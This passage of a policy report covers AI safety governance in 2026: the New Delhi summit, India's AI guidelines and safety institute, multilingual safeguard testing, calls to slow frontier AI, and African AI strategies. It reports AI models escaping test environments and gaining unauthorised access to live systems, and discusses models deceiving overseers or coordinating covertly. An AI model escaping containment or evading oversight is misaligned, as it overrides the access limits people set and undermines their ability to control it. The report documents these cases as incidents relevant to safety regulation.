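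In September 2026, four of the New Delhi signers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) joined Nvidia and xAI in signing a White House pledge on frontier AI that includes independent audits, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. This pledge is also voluntary, but the four companies were evidently willing to promise the US government more than they had promised in India in February. Fear of frontier models had grown in the meantime, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the New Delhi text lacked any outside check partly because the hosts asked for so little.

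The deadline for the usage data has not yet passed. In June, four months after the summit, Ravindran still described the measurements as something the companies "are promising to make". He considered the promise a major step because governments cannot make sensible policy on jobs without knowing where people use AI. He also counts job losses as a safety matter because he thinks AI is not yet ready to act without people.

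Governments can learn rather little about catastrophic risk from usage data. The data record what people do with a released model, while evaluators testing for dangerous capabilities have to find out what the model could do before anyone tries. Aggregation makes this worse, because a table of percentages won't show the one user in ten million who seeks help with a pathogen. The data could still help by showing which languages people use, and therefore where developers most need to test their safeguards.

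### The Trusted AI Commons

The working group on Safe and Trusted AI, which Ravindran chaired with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan, was the part of the official programme closest to the Bletchley agenda. Its members were countries and international organisations, and it included no companies. Ravindran recalled that the three chairs agreed from the start that regulation should not stifle AI adoption, and that they never disagreed about the substance of what they produced.

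Their main product was the Trusted AI Commons, the shared store of tests and tools first planned as an AI Safety Commons. At a December 2025 meeting announced in CeRAI's *Conclave on Safe and Trusted AI* (2025), the group was already discussing whether countries needed such a store. CeRAI is Ravindran's research centre for responsible AI at IIT Madras.

A government that wants to use a chatbot in rural clinics needs to know whether it is safe there, but the available tests come mostly from richer countries and may not cover the local language or diseases. The Commons would collect benchmarks, datasets, testing protocols and advice suited to places with little money or data, so that each country would not have to start from scratch.

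The Commons had not opened by June 2026, but its organisers had begun gathering material and Ravindran expected an announcement soon. Countries had not committed enough money for it to develop its own tests, so for now it would only collect other people's work and make it easier to find. Ravindran hoped that gaps in the collection would later attract research funding. India would host the Commons, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had agreed to link to the material from its own catalogue. According to Ravindran, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia all supported the idea, although supporting a free library of tests requires little of a company.

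The group's other product was scaled back before the summit. Transformer had reported the week before that it would be a "global governance framework for AI", but the group produced a guidance note, which Ravindran emphasized was not a framework. The note lists issues that a national AI policy should address, including access to computing power and training as well as regulation, and lets each country decide how to address them. Twenty-two countries endorsed it. Ravindran thought almost none of them would have done so if it had prescribed specific policies.

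Ravindran rejected the criticism that the summit neglected safety, estimating that more than 60% of its events dealt with it. But his figure covers "access, safety, cross-border collaboration, and related matters", which would describe most events at any AI summit. He argued more persuasively that where AI could bring basic health care to people who have none, it makes no sense to open the conversation with a tiny probability of extinction. That is a fair point about where to begin, but it does not explain why the declaration leaves out risk entirely.

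He also acknowledged how fast the risks had changed. Models had since proved able to find and exploit software flaws without human help, which he said people had not expected, and some open-weight models seemed to have significant abilities of this kind. He describes the Commons as a way to test systems that a country is about to put to use, so it would not obviously help a government find out whether a new model is dangerous in itself.

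### Safeguards that weaken outside English

The New Delhi and Bletchley agendas overlap on one problem, the safety of models in languages other than English. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that screen inputs and outputs, but much of the material they use for this is in English. A model may therefore handle Hindi or Swahili well enough to answer a dangerous question, but refuse such questions less reliably than it would in English.

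It is unfair that a Swahili speaker gets a less safe product than an English speaker does. The gap also weakens safeguards against catastrophic risk, because people all over the world use the same model, and a pathogen made with its help would spread beyond the speakers of one language. A company that has tested its safeguards against biological weapons only in English does not know whether its model is below the risk threshold the company set.

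A model with poor Swahili also gives poorer help in Swahili, which limits the danger. But the New Delhi signers have promised to work on that weakness. If they improve a model's command of a language faster than its safeguards in that language, they will make the gap more dangerous.

The most relevant evidence comes from a joint test by government safety institutes, which Singapore's institute led in 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that the institutes tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Swahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around the safeguards. The safeguards varied in strength across languages and types of harm.

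The testers also had both human reviewers and a second AI model judge whether the answers were safe. Developers often use an AI judge to save time, but it was more reliable in some languages than in others. A good score in a less common language may therefore mean that the model is safe, or that the AI judge marked unsafe answers as safe.

This test shows that companies cannot assume a safeguard that works in English will work in another language, and that they need people who speak that language to check. It does not establish how large the gap is for catastrophic risks, because it did not cover biological or chemical weapons and its two models are now well behind the frontier.

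The tools for finding out are still limited. Bhatia and her co-authors cite a Microsoft Research survey that found that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Many tests are translated from English and can miss what matters locally. A health test written for the United States may include few questions about tuberculosis, which is far more common in India. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave another example at a summit session covered by Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). A pregnant woman whose waters have broken may use a local phrase that translates as "thrown away water", and a system that takes it literally could miss an emergency.

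Microsoft is helping to extend AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry-backed organisation MLCommons, with a test that does not start from English. Smith and Crampton describe a pilot set of 7,000 prompts combining text and images in Hindi, Tamil, Malay, Japanese and Korean. Academic and government institutions in India, Japan, South Korea and Singapore are partners. Microsoft Research is also working with the Indian data company Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on Samiksha, a method for testing AI in Indian settings. Community health workers helped design it and told the developers which terms people use and how long they want answers to be.

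None of the five languages in the AILuminate pilot is African. The African benchmark that Smith and Crampton mention covers 39 languages, but it measures how well systems recognise speech. In much of Africa, people may be unable to use AI at all without speech recognition. Still, Microsoft is further along in measuring what AI can do in African languages than in measuring whether it is safe in them.

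The language-testing pledge could help close this gap, but only if companies choose to include dangerous requests in their tests, since the pledge does not single them out. A company could satisfy it by checking how well its model explains algebra in Tamil, which would do nothing about catastrophic risk. The Geneva hosts might ask companies to repeat their existing tests for severe risks in a fixed list of languages and publish the results, a small change that both camps could support.

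### Safety work beside the main programme

Much of the discussion of frontier risk in New Delhi took place at separate events, three of them held by the dialogue group AI Safety Connect. LatestLY's *AISC, DGA Group Convene Industry Leaders to Address Frontier AI Safety* describes the second, an evening at the Imperial Hotel a few hours after Vaishnaw announced the company commitments. Technology companies, banks and officials discussed how business could help shape safety standards for frontier AI. The consultancy DGA Group co-hosted the evening, so it was well placed to report later on how often weapons and loss of control came up at side events, though it also had an interest in what it reported.

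Another series of sessions, on International AI Safety Coordination, ended with a discussion among ministers, heads of international bodies and safety experts. According to *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, from NeGD, the Indian government's digital services agency, they discussed how developing economies could act together to shape safety standards instead of merely following those set by others. The discussion linked frontier safety to the Global South's bargaining power, which the declaration's negotiators had not done.

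The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published about two weeks before the summit, addresses the same two concerns. It covers misuse for weapons and cyberattacks, loss of control and wider effects on society, and also finds that AI performs unevenly across languages. Governments commissioned the series after Bletchley to give them a shared account of the science, and more than a hundred experts worked on this edition under the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Vaishnaw, the Indian minister, wrote a foreword to it, but the declaration from the summit he hosted that month does not mention any of AI's dangers.

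Indian officials seem to have seen these as different jobs. Abhishek Singh accepted that the report had identified the risks of frontier models, but argued that countries also need tools to detect and address them. Ravindran recommended the report's previous edition to everyone and said he disagreed with much of the current one.

Singh made his remark at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February. Digital Watch lists its founders as the Digital Futures Lab and CeRAI in India, the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. The Asia Group counts 15 research institutions at the launch. Transformer had called it the Global South Research Network on AI Safety before the summit, so "trustworthy" replaced "safety" in this name too.

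Urvashi Aneja, who runs the Digital Futures Lab, pointed out that many countries of the Global South are unlikely to have a safety institute of their own soon. Independent groups close to the clinics, courts and schools that use AI can notice harms that a laboratory would miss. The network planned five projects for its first year:

- benchmarks for AI in several languages;
- a classification of harms to women, for use in a database of incidents;
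- guidance for governments that buy AI systems;
- better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs;
- a study of whether AI health tools serve doctors and nurses.

None of these deals directly with weapons or loss of control. The language benchmarks come closest, and Singh thought the network could also use them to help make companies comply with the commitments they had signed the day before. The New Delhi pledges have no outside examiner, and the network could fill that role if the companies allowed it and somebody paid. Natasha Crampton of Microsoft raised the practical difficulty of extending careful work with local communities to thousands of languages and keeping it going as models change. The Masakhane African Language Hub, for example, works on 50 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages.

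Amir Banifatemi of the IT company Cognizant doubted that goodwill would be enough, saying that companies do not budget for safety because "there is no penalty of not being safe". Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, called the network timely but late. He said Kenya was the only Global South country in the international group of safety institutes. Kenya had taken part in the joint language test, which included Swahili. India had not taken part, although the test's ten languages included Telugu, which has tens of millions of speakers in India.

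## India's own AI policy and the 2026 calls to slow down

India already had a domestic AI policy when it hosted the summit. In November 2025 the IT ministry published the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, written by a committee that Balaraman Ravindran chaired and Abhishek Singh sat on. Both also shaped the summit's work on safety. The guidelines are recommendations with no legal force of their own.

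### Innovation over restraint

The committee adapted its seven starting principles, again called sutras, from a Reserve Bank of India report on AI in finance. Six of them would fit almost any country's AI policy: trust, people first, fairness, accountability, systems that users can understand, and safety together with resilience and sustainability. The other, "Innovation over Restraint", is more distinctive. It puts responsible innovation before "cautionary restraint", other things being equal. But other things are not equal when a model may be dangerous, and the committee did not explain how likely or severe a harm would have to be before restraint should take priority.

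The committee wanted India to regulate the uses of AI rather than the underlying technology. Each regulator would handle AI in its own field, so the Reserve Bank would oversee a bank's lending model and the health authorities a diagnostic tool. This would leave nobody clearly responsible for a general-purpose model that a company has built but not yet released, the stage when catastrophic-risk norms matter most.

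The committee also concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", because existing laws cover many of the harms. The criminal code and the Information Technology Act apply to impersonation with deepfakes, and data protection law applies to training models on personal data without consent. Where the laws have gaps, the committee preferred to amend them. For example, Indian law forbids doctors to determine the sex of a foetus for selective abortion, and the committee wanted a review of whether that law covers AI models that read scans.

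The government took this approach in February 2026, when it tightened its IT rules. Platforms now have three hours to remove AI-generated content once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026).

Relying on existing law saves time and spares small companies a new set of rules. But most of the committee's examples concern harm already done, whereas the Seoul commitments are meant to stop a dangerous model from reaching anyone. The committee's long-term plan does include new laws for "emerging risks and capabilities".

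### Loss of control in the guidelines

Loss of control is one of the committee's six categories of risk, along with malicious use, bias, lack of transparency, systemic risks and threats to national security. India's domestic policy is therefore more open about catastrophic risk than the declaration India negotiated three months later, which does not identify any harm. The national security category covers cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and autonomous weapons. None of the categories mentions help with biological or chemical weapons, a main concern at Bletchley and Seoul.

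The committee recommended that people be able to review or override an AI system at critical decision points, to guard against loss of control. It suggested automated checks and circuit breakers for high-speed trading, where nobody can react in time. It also wanted regular testing, audit trails and reporting in critical sectors.

These are sensible measures for a system that misbehaves in a bank or a power grid. They would do less against the risk ministers described at Seoul, that a model evades oversight by deceiving people, because a human reviewer can catch only what the model's outputs reveal. The committee did warn that advanced systems might coordinate through covert protocols and cause "disruptive loss of control", and it recommended research and simulation exercises to prepare for this.

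However, it did not recommend a capability threshold, or a duty to test models before release and withhold any that prove too dangerous. Eighteen months earlier in Seoul, India had joined other governments in planning to identify thresholds for severe risks.

The committee wanted India to classify risks by evidence of real harm. Much of that evidence would come from a national database of AI incidents, to which organisations could report without fear of penalties. This approach should work for deepfakes and unfair loan decisions, which happen often enough to be counted. It is poorly suited to catastrophic risks, because regulators must act before the first catastrophe.

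Reports of near misses could partly fill the gap. If a model tried to break out of its test environment and failed, regulators would want to know. But the *India AI Governance Guidelines* are inconsistent about whether this would count as an incident. The main text uses an OECD definition that requires actual harm, while the glossary includes unpredictable behaviour that could cause harm.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

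The committee assigned much of the technical work to the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government had recently set up within the IndiaAI Mission, its national AI programme. The institute has a central hub that works with universities, start-ups, companies and ministries, which take on individual projects. IndiaAI says the institute's purpose is to research AI governance and approaches to safety that are "relevant to the developing world".

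Under the guidelines, the institute would test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators, train officials and represent India in the international network of safety institutes. It would also forecast AI's effects on online safety, privacy, data governance, labour and competition, but the list does not include catastrophic risk. The committee asked the government to give the institute adequate resources and a dedicated secretariat, which suggests it did not yet have them.

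The research projects have a similar focus. The IndiaAI Mission chose eight in a first round and five more in October 2025, from over 400 proposals (Press Information Bureau, 2025). The second group covers deepfake detection, forensic analysis, bias and tools for evaluating generative AI (ETV Bharat, 2025). Researchers could adapt some of the evaluation tools to severe risks, but that was not the stated aim.

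As of late 2026, the institute does not seem to have published a test of any frontier model for dangerous capabilities. In August, its British counterpart was examining whether Kimi K3 could escape from a sealed environment. The difference is partly deliberate, since a country whose courts and clinics use AI made abroad has good reason to test first for bias and for failures in its own languages. But India then has to rely on foreign governments, or on the developers themselves, to find out whether a new model is dangerous.

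### Caste, language and welfare

*ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia et al., 2026) shows what safety can mean when researchers start from Indian conditions. The white paper, from Ashoka University and the EkStep Foundation, is not government policy, but it attempts the kind of India-specific risk classification that the committee had asked for.

They define a safety risk as a hazard that comes from a flaw in a system's design, and test for this by asking whether a new version of the system could reduce the risk. A lending model that rejects good applicants because its training data were skewed counts, because the developers can retrain it. So does a malicious deepfake, because better safeguards might have stopped the user from making it. A flood that destroys the data centre does not count, since no new version would help.

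Caste is their main example of a risk that Western lists omit. They cite DECASTE, a 2025 study that found that large language models repeat caste stereotypes. Many Indians use initials to hide their caste, which makes both bias and privacy breaches harder to detect. Another example is language, because a welfare system that works poorly in regional languages may exclude the people who most need it, and an error can deprive someone of support they need to survive.

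Aggarwal and colleagues also treat a missed benefit as a risk. A farming tool that helps large landowners but not smallholders with poor internet connections has failed, even if it leaves nobody worse off. This expresses the development-first position in terms of risk. On this view, delay can itself be unsafe because people go without help that AI could have given them.

The paper excludes wider effects on society, such as job losses and digital addiction, although it considers some of these among AI's most existential threats. It also excludes weapons that work as intended. The first version of its risk database covers only education and lending.

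Even so, their definition is broad enough to include much of the Bletchley agenda. If missing safeguards make a deepfake a design failure, they do the same when a model helps someone make a pathogen. The test stops working once someone has released the pathogen, because a new version of the model would not recall it. The authors also argue that developers and officials can and must assess how severe an AI failure would be, even when nobody can estimate its probability. They apply this argument to schools and loans, but it is also a good reason to pay attention to catastrophic risk.

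### The June 2026 withdrawal

Aggarwal and colleagues warned that heavy reliance on foreign AI services would make India's identity and payment systems fragile. Four months later, on 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department showed how suddenly access could end when it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic had just launched. Anthropic had to withdraw both models, its two most advanced, until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

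In February, Michael Kratsios urged India to build its AI sovereignty on American technology. In June, S. Krishnan went to Washington for the second summit of Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group that India had joined in New Delhi, and asked how reliable access to that technology would be. If India was to build the technology into its public services, he said, "we can't have abrupt cutoffs". He said the Americans had explained their concerns and how they would ensure that access would not be a problem for "trusted partners", according to ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026).

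He did not describe a written guarantee, and the US government decides who counts as a trusted partner. It had earlier treated India as a second-tier partner, so Indian officials had reason to want a firmer commitment.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of the Indian users or services that lost access. The direct damage was probably small, because few organisations could have come to depend on such new models and the gap lasted less than three weeks. The effect on official thinking appears to have lasted longer. The government began work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure, as Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*. In November it was considering whether to ask critical sectors such as defence and aerospace to prefer Indian models and avoid foreign frontier systems, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely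 to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). That would protect these sectors from a cutoff but leave them with less capable models.

On the day of the US order, Krishnan launched Varya, a state-backed Indian model that makes videos. He said it proved that India "won't be second to anybody" in such efforts, as quoted in The Pioneer's *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026). India's programme has grown since August 2025, when it was supporting four start-ups to build sovereign models, meaning models developed in India and under Indian control. By September 2026 India had identified 20 proposals for support, including Sarvam's 105-billion-parameter language model, according to Business Standard's *Why India needs to keep its AI push going* (2026).

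The computing figures are more modest. By February, India had made over 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI, available at subsidised rates, with a target of 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary. By July the mission had allocated 9.3 million GPU-hours, which all 38,000 chips running continuously would supply in about ten days. Either many of the chips were not yet in use, or Indian developers needed less computing power than was available.

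The withdrawal may also affect how India views catastrophic-risk norms. If a company withdrew a model because it was too dangerous, an Indian hospital using it would lose access just as it would under an export control, and India would have no formal say in either decision. Indian officials might accept such norms more readily if they helped set the thresholds and had some warning before a model was withdrawn.

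### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow down. He wrote that not developing AI would deprive humanity of its benefits, but that "building it too fast is reckless", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei warns against racing ahead on AI models* (2026). He wanted a coordinated slowdown to give people time to understand the risks, AFP reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Is It Possible To Slow Down Development of Artificial Intelligence?* (2026).

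OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk quickly backed Anthropic's Dario Amodei, according to Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s warning* (2026). Mithun MK (2026) also lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among Amodei's backers in *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*.

The warning followed several incidents. MK recounts that in July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations.

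Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, especially while competitors keep going. At the end of November, Amodei postponed the training of Anthropic's next flagship model until January. He also proposed five principles for legislation on frontier AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026). The Trump administration opposed a halt, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

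On 21 September, unnamed officials at India's IT ministry responded to the calls by telling the Press Trust of India that the country had no reason to pause its research because "we are not at the frontier end of it." They said India had never set out mainly to build frontier models and wanted applications and models that would work for its people. They were concerned about safety but did not think this required a pause, according to Business Standard's *No reason for India to slow AI push, focus is on applications* (2026).

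This was a reasonable answer to reporters who had asked whether India would slow its own work. It did not address Amodei's proposal, which was aimed at the companies with the most advanced models. Those companies could slow down while Indian developers carried on with speech recognition and medical tools, and the slowdown might help India catch up. The officials did not say whether India would support an agreement among frontier developers or want a role in checking compliance.

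The officials were more definite about incidents, saying that companies' existing duty to report cyber incidents to the authorities covers AI agents that act beyond their instructions. The ministry was tightening the deadlines for these reports and the requirements for what they must contain. This is stricter than the penalty-free database in the guidelines, and it could give India its own evidence about models that get out of control.

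A few days earlier, IT minister Ashwini Vaishnaw had said that AI needed regulation and that this was "primarily about user safety". He thought it was harder to imagine how to keep AI safe than how to keep a physical technology such as nuclear power safe. The comparison suggests that he took the problem seriously, but "user safety" is a narrow term for it, because most victims of an AI-assisted cyberattack or a man-made epidemic would not be users of the model that made it possible.

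### The debate in India

Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA that wider adoption, and managing its consequences, was the more immediate concern for a country not yet pushing the frontier of AI (*Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing*, 2026). Sweta Kumari similarly argued in Business Standard that a pause on frontier models in the United States gave India no reason to stop building applications and infrastructure, and that slowing down too would delay abilities India was only starting to develop.

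This argument is convincing as a defence of India's own projects, but it does not show that Indians have less to lose from an accident or attack involving a frontier model. Several columnists thought that India should therefore have a say in how companies develop such models.

In *Ahimsa against extinction* (Business Standard, 2026), written on the eve of Gandhi's birthday, Ajay Kumar said that a few laboratories might control the most capable AI but the consequences would reach everyone. (Ahimsa means non-violence.) He proposed that India write capability thresholds into regulation. Requirements for testing, oversight and deployment would tighten as a model crossed each threshold, much as laboratories take greater precautions with more dangerous pathogens.

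Kumar also argued that rules based on how people use AI may not be enough, because a system's risk can change while its official use stays the same. For example, a company might install an AI system to answer customers' questions, which seems a low-risk use, and the system might later gain the ability to find errors in the organisation and correct them on its own. Kumar aimed this criticism at the EU's AI Act, though he acknowledged that the Act also sets duties for general-purpose models. The criticism applies more strongly to India's guidelines, which concentrate on uses and set no such duties.

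MK went further and wanted India to support a temporary pause that outsiders could verify. Independent evaluators would work inside frontier companies with access to training systems, safety practices and incident reports, and governments would agree on thresholds that would trigger more tests or a temporary halt. He complained that the BRICS leaders, who had just met in New Delhi, had offered no restraint on frontier development. He insisted that a pause must not become a way for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead. A third column, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026), urged the government to use the moment to shape AI safety through legislation and set an example for other emerging economies.

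None of these writers spoke for the government, and their proposals face two practical problems. India would need people who can test frontier models, which is why Kumar wanted the IndiaAI Mission to invest in adversarial testing and model evaluation. It would also need leverage over foreign companies, and it has some because few of them would want to lose a market of 1.45 billion people. But to enforce a threshold, India would ultimately have to block a model, and its own users would then face the kind of cutoff that Krishnan had objected to in June. A threat to block models would be more credible if several countries made it together, or if Indian models were good enough substitutes.

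### Towards an AI law

The government was already changing its position on domestic regulation before Amodei's appeal. In early July, Krishnan said that existing laws had dealt with AI's initial challenges but that India might need dedicated legislation as the risks evolved (Rakesh Kumar, 2026, *Govt weighs new AI law as evolving technology raises fresh concerns*).

On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, covering deepfakes, cybersecurity, psychological disorders and skills, and called safety its most important point. He said industry would have to take primary responsibility and laws would have to work together with technical solutions, The New Indian Express reported. Two weeks later, less than a year after the committee found a separate law unnecessary, he said that AI's risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public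 Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

Cybersecurity is the only subject Vaishnaw listed that clearly overlaps with the catastrophic-risk norms. India could pass a strict law on deepfakes and chatbots that harm their users and still have no rule on dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

The ministry missed its own deadline for the consultation paper, which had still not appeared by 6 December. It attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026). The delay may also have had other causes, but the ministry was now citing frontier models as a reason to reconsider its plans, after its officials had treated them in September as a reason India could carry on as before.

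## African governments' AI strategies

Indian officials defended their focus on applications by saying that India was not at the frontier of AI. African governments are further from it still, and most of what they publish about AI concerns how to use it for economic growth. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, tried to find out how much attention this leaves for safety. They read 35 speeches, press releases and other statements that ten African states and the African Union (AU), the continent's 55-member political body, made between 2023 and 2026. They also read the AU's AI strategy and the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries. (Their introduction gives the number as twelve, but their method and results cover thirteen.)

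Development came first everywhere. Attention to safety varied much more, and it went mostly to harms that AI is already causing.

### Proximate and structural safety

Iluobe and Selvan divide AI safety into two kinds. Proximate safety concerns near-term risks from systems already in use, such as disinformation, election manipulation, surveillance, bias and cybercrime. National regulators can do a good deal about these. Structural safety concerns longer-term risks that may grow as AI becomes more capable and that no country can manage alone. These include the concentration of power in a few states or companies, the weakening of democracy and human oversight, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare.

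A fake recording of a candidate on the eve of an election is a proximate risk, because a regulator can order platforms to remove it. It would be a structural risk if a foreign company's models ran so much of a country's economy that its government could not refuse the company's terms. The two risks are connected because disinformation can weaken the institutions that would have to resist the company.

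The distinction between structural and proximate safety is useful, but it does not separate catastrophic risks from other risks. Loss of control is structural, cyberattacks are mostly proximate, and help with biological weapons is not clearly either. A government could pay close attention to structural safety because it worries about Big Tech, without having thought about engineered pathogens. The study is therefore only indirect evidence of what African governments think about catastrophic risk.

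### Scores for strategies and speeches

All thirteen national strategies scored high for their emphasis on development. Six scored low on safety, and only Morocco's and Nigeria's scored high.

| Government | Safety in strategy | Safety in speeches and statements |
|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High |
| Nigeria | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana, Rwanda | Medium-high | Medium |
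| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire, Zambia | Low | Low |
| Benin, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal | Low | Not scored |
| Uganda | Not scored | Low |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high |

When governments discussed risk, they usually meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little discussion of concentrated power or the dangers of increasingly capable frontier systems. They only partly accept the explanation that safety is a luxury for poor states. They add that near-term harms have identifiable victims, fit regulators' existing work, and often hurt politicians directly, as deepfakes do.

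Morocco was the only country with a cautious tone in both its strategy and its speeches, and the only one whose speeches scored below high on development. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that it has gone further than any other African country in stressing the risks of advanced AI, but they do not quote a Moroccan text that does so. The best-documented example of Moroccan caution in other sources is a report by the National Human Rights Council, which wants developers to build human rights into AI systems from the start. Morocco's caution may therefore concern rights more than loss of control over AI.

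Ethiopia's AI strategy scored medium-high on safety, but its speeches scored low and presented AI as a way to make the country a centre of excellence. "Our slumber worries me more than AI," Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed said in 2026. Officials who draft a strategy have reason to cover every subject that donors and international bodies expect, while a prime minister chooses what to emphasise. Of the nine countries with both scores, four scored lower on safety in their speeches than in their strategies, and only South Africa scored higher.

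Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda signed both the Bletchley Declaration and the Seoul ministerial statement. All three score fairly well on safety, but if Iluobe and Selvan are right, these countries' domestic policies reflect little of what they accepted in Seoul about loss of control.

### Weaknesses of the method

The sample has only thirty-five statements from eleven governments and bodies, an average of about three each, so one speech at an investment conference could change a country's score. Iluobe and Selvan included only statements that were mainly about AI, and left some out because of language. That may be why Benin, Egypt, Mauritania and Senegal, where officials mostly work in French or Arabic, have no score for speeches. The set of strategies is also incomplete. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) lists four more countries with a strategy or draft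 by July 2025: Algeria, Lesotho, Mauritius and Tunisia.

Iluobe and Selvan scored the documents by hand because there were too few for automated text analysis. But they do not list the 35 statements or explain whether they scored them independently, so nobody else can repeat the scoring. Their descriptions also do not always match their scores. For example, they group Ethiopia with Zambia and Senegal as countries that concentrate on adoption, although Ethiopia's strategy scored medium-high on safety.

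A more serious problem is that the study gives each document a single safety score, which does not separate proximate from structural safety. The finding that structural risks are missing therefore depends on the study's description of the texts, and some of its classifications are doubtful. It counts Kenya's concerns about "data colonialism" and the power of platforms as proximate, although the concentration of power in a few companies is structural by its own definition. African governments may therefore worry more about structural risks than the study suggests, though mainly about dependence on foreign companies and much less about loss of control.

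The study also measures what governments publish rather than what they do, a limitation it acknowledges. Nigeria's strategy scored high and includes a formal system for assessing risk, but Okolo and Raji found that four Nigerian AI bills were still pending after passing their second reading in December 2024. The bill they examined most closely requires risk assessment but does not classify systems by level of risk.

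There are also no scores for countries outside Africa, such as France or Brazil, so it is impossible to tell how far this pattern is specific to Africa. The finding on development is hard to doubt because it holds for every strategy, but the ranking of countries on safety is much less certain.

### The African Union's strategy and the Kigali declaration

The African Union's executive council adopted the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) in Accra in July 2024. Its main list of risks has four groups: harm to the environment, "system-level" risks such as bias and loss of privacy, "structural" risks (lost jobs, gender inequality, unequal access and intellectual property), and threats to African values. The list does not include weapons or loss of control. The term "structural" has a different meaning in Iluobe and Selvan's study.

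Catastrophic risk comes up later in the strategy. The section on safety and security borrows a list of threats from a British government paper on frontier AI, including cyberattacks and the use of generative AI in critical infrastructure and military systems. It also describes how AI could escalate a conflict by wrongly predicting an attack. One side puts its forces on alert, the other responds in kind, and each response seems to confirm the prediction. The section on diplomacy calls on the AU Commission to lead Africa's participation in debates about the "existential risks of AI", but the strategy does not explain what these risks are.

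The strategy's most interesting proposal is an independent regional ethics board to review applications from research groups that want to develop new large-scale AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. In one respect this is stricter than the Seoul commitments, under which companies assess their own models, because outsiders would examine a system before anyone built it. But the strategy does not define which risks would be unacceptable or give the board an explicit power to reject applications. A company training a model in California would have no obvious reason to apply, so the board would probably review African projects, which are the least likely to reach the frontier.

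The AU also wants a centre of excellence on AI safety and security, an annual conference on the subject, and an expert group on peace and security. It has since appointed an advisory group on peace and security. Okolo and Raji describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could lead to a binding agreement. The timetable is slow. It sets aside 2025 and 2026 for setting up institutions and raising money, schedules a review for 2027, and starts the core projects only in 2028.

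Ministers and officials signed a second continental text, the Africa Declaration on AI, in Kigali on 4 April 2025. The version in AI Expo Africa's *Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists 52 states as signatories, along with the AU and Smart Africa, an alliance that promotes digital development. The signatories promised to train AI specialists, share data, build computing infrastructure under African control and favour African suppliers. They also announced a $60 billion Africa AI Fund and endorsed an Africa AI Council and a scientific panel.

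The declaration's preamble refers to the outcomes of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, but the commitments do not build on their safety work. The signatories mention AI's risks three times, always together with its benefits or opportunities, and name no catastrophic ones. They accept that safeguards must prevent harm, but do not call for thresholds or tests of dangerous capabilities. Still, the declaration uses the word "risk", while the New Delhi Declaration, issued ten months later, does not. Its economic promises are also much more concrete than New Delhi's, although the $60 billion for the fund it announces may be hard to raise.

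### An African agenda for AI safety

Researchers have gone further than governments. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), a white paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, starts from the risk categories of the *International AI Safety Report* (malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society) and examines what each means in Africa.

Much of their evidence concerns politics. Altered audio clips and automated social media accounts worsened ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and OpenAI banned accounts that had used ChatGPT to try to influence Ghana's presidential election. Ghanaian fraudsters use deepfakes to impersonate relatives and steal mobile money. The authors also expect automation to threaten outsourced office work, which several English-speaking African countries had counted on for development. They fear more electronic waste at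 sites such as Agbogbloshie in Accra, which already receives about 15,000 tons.

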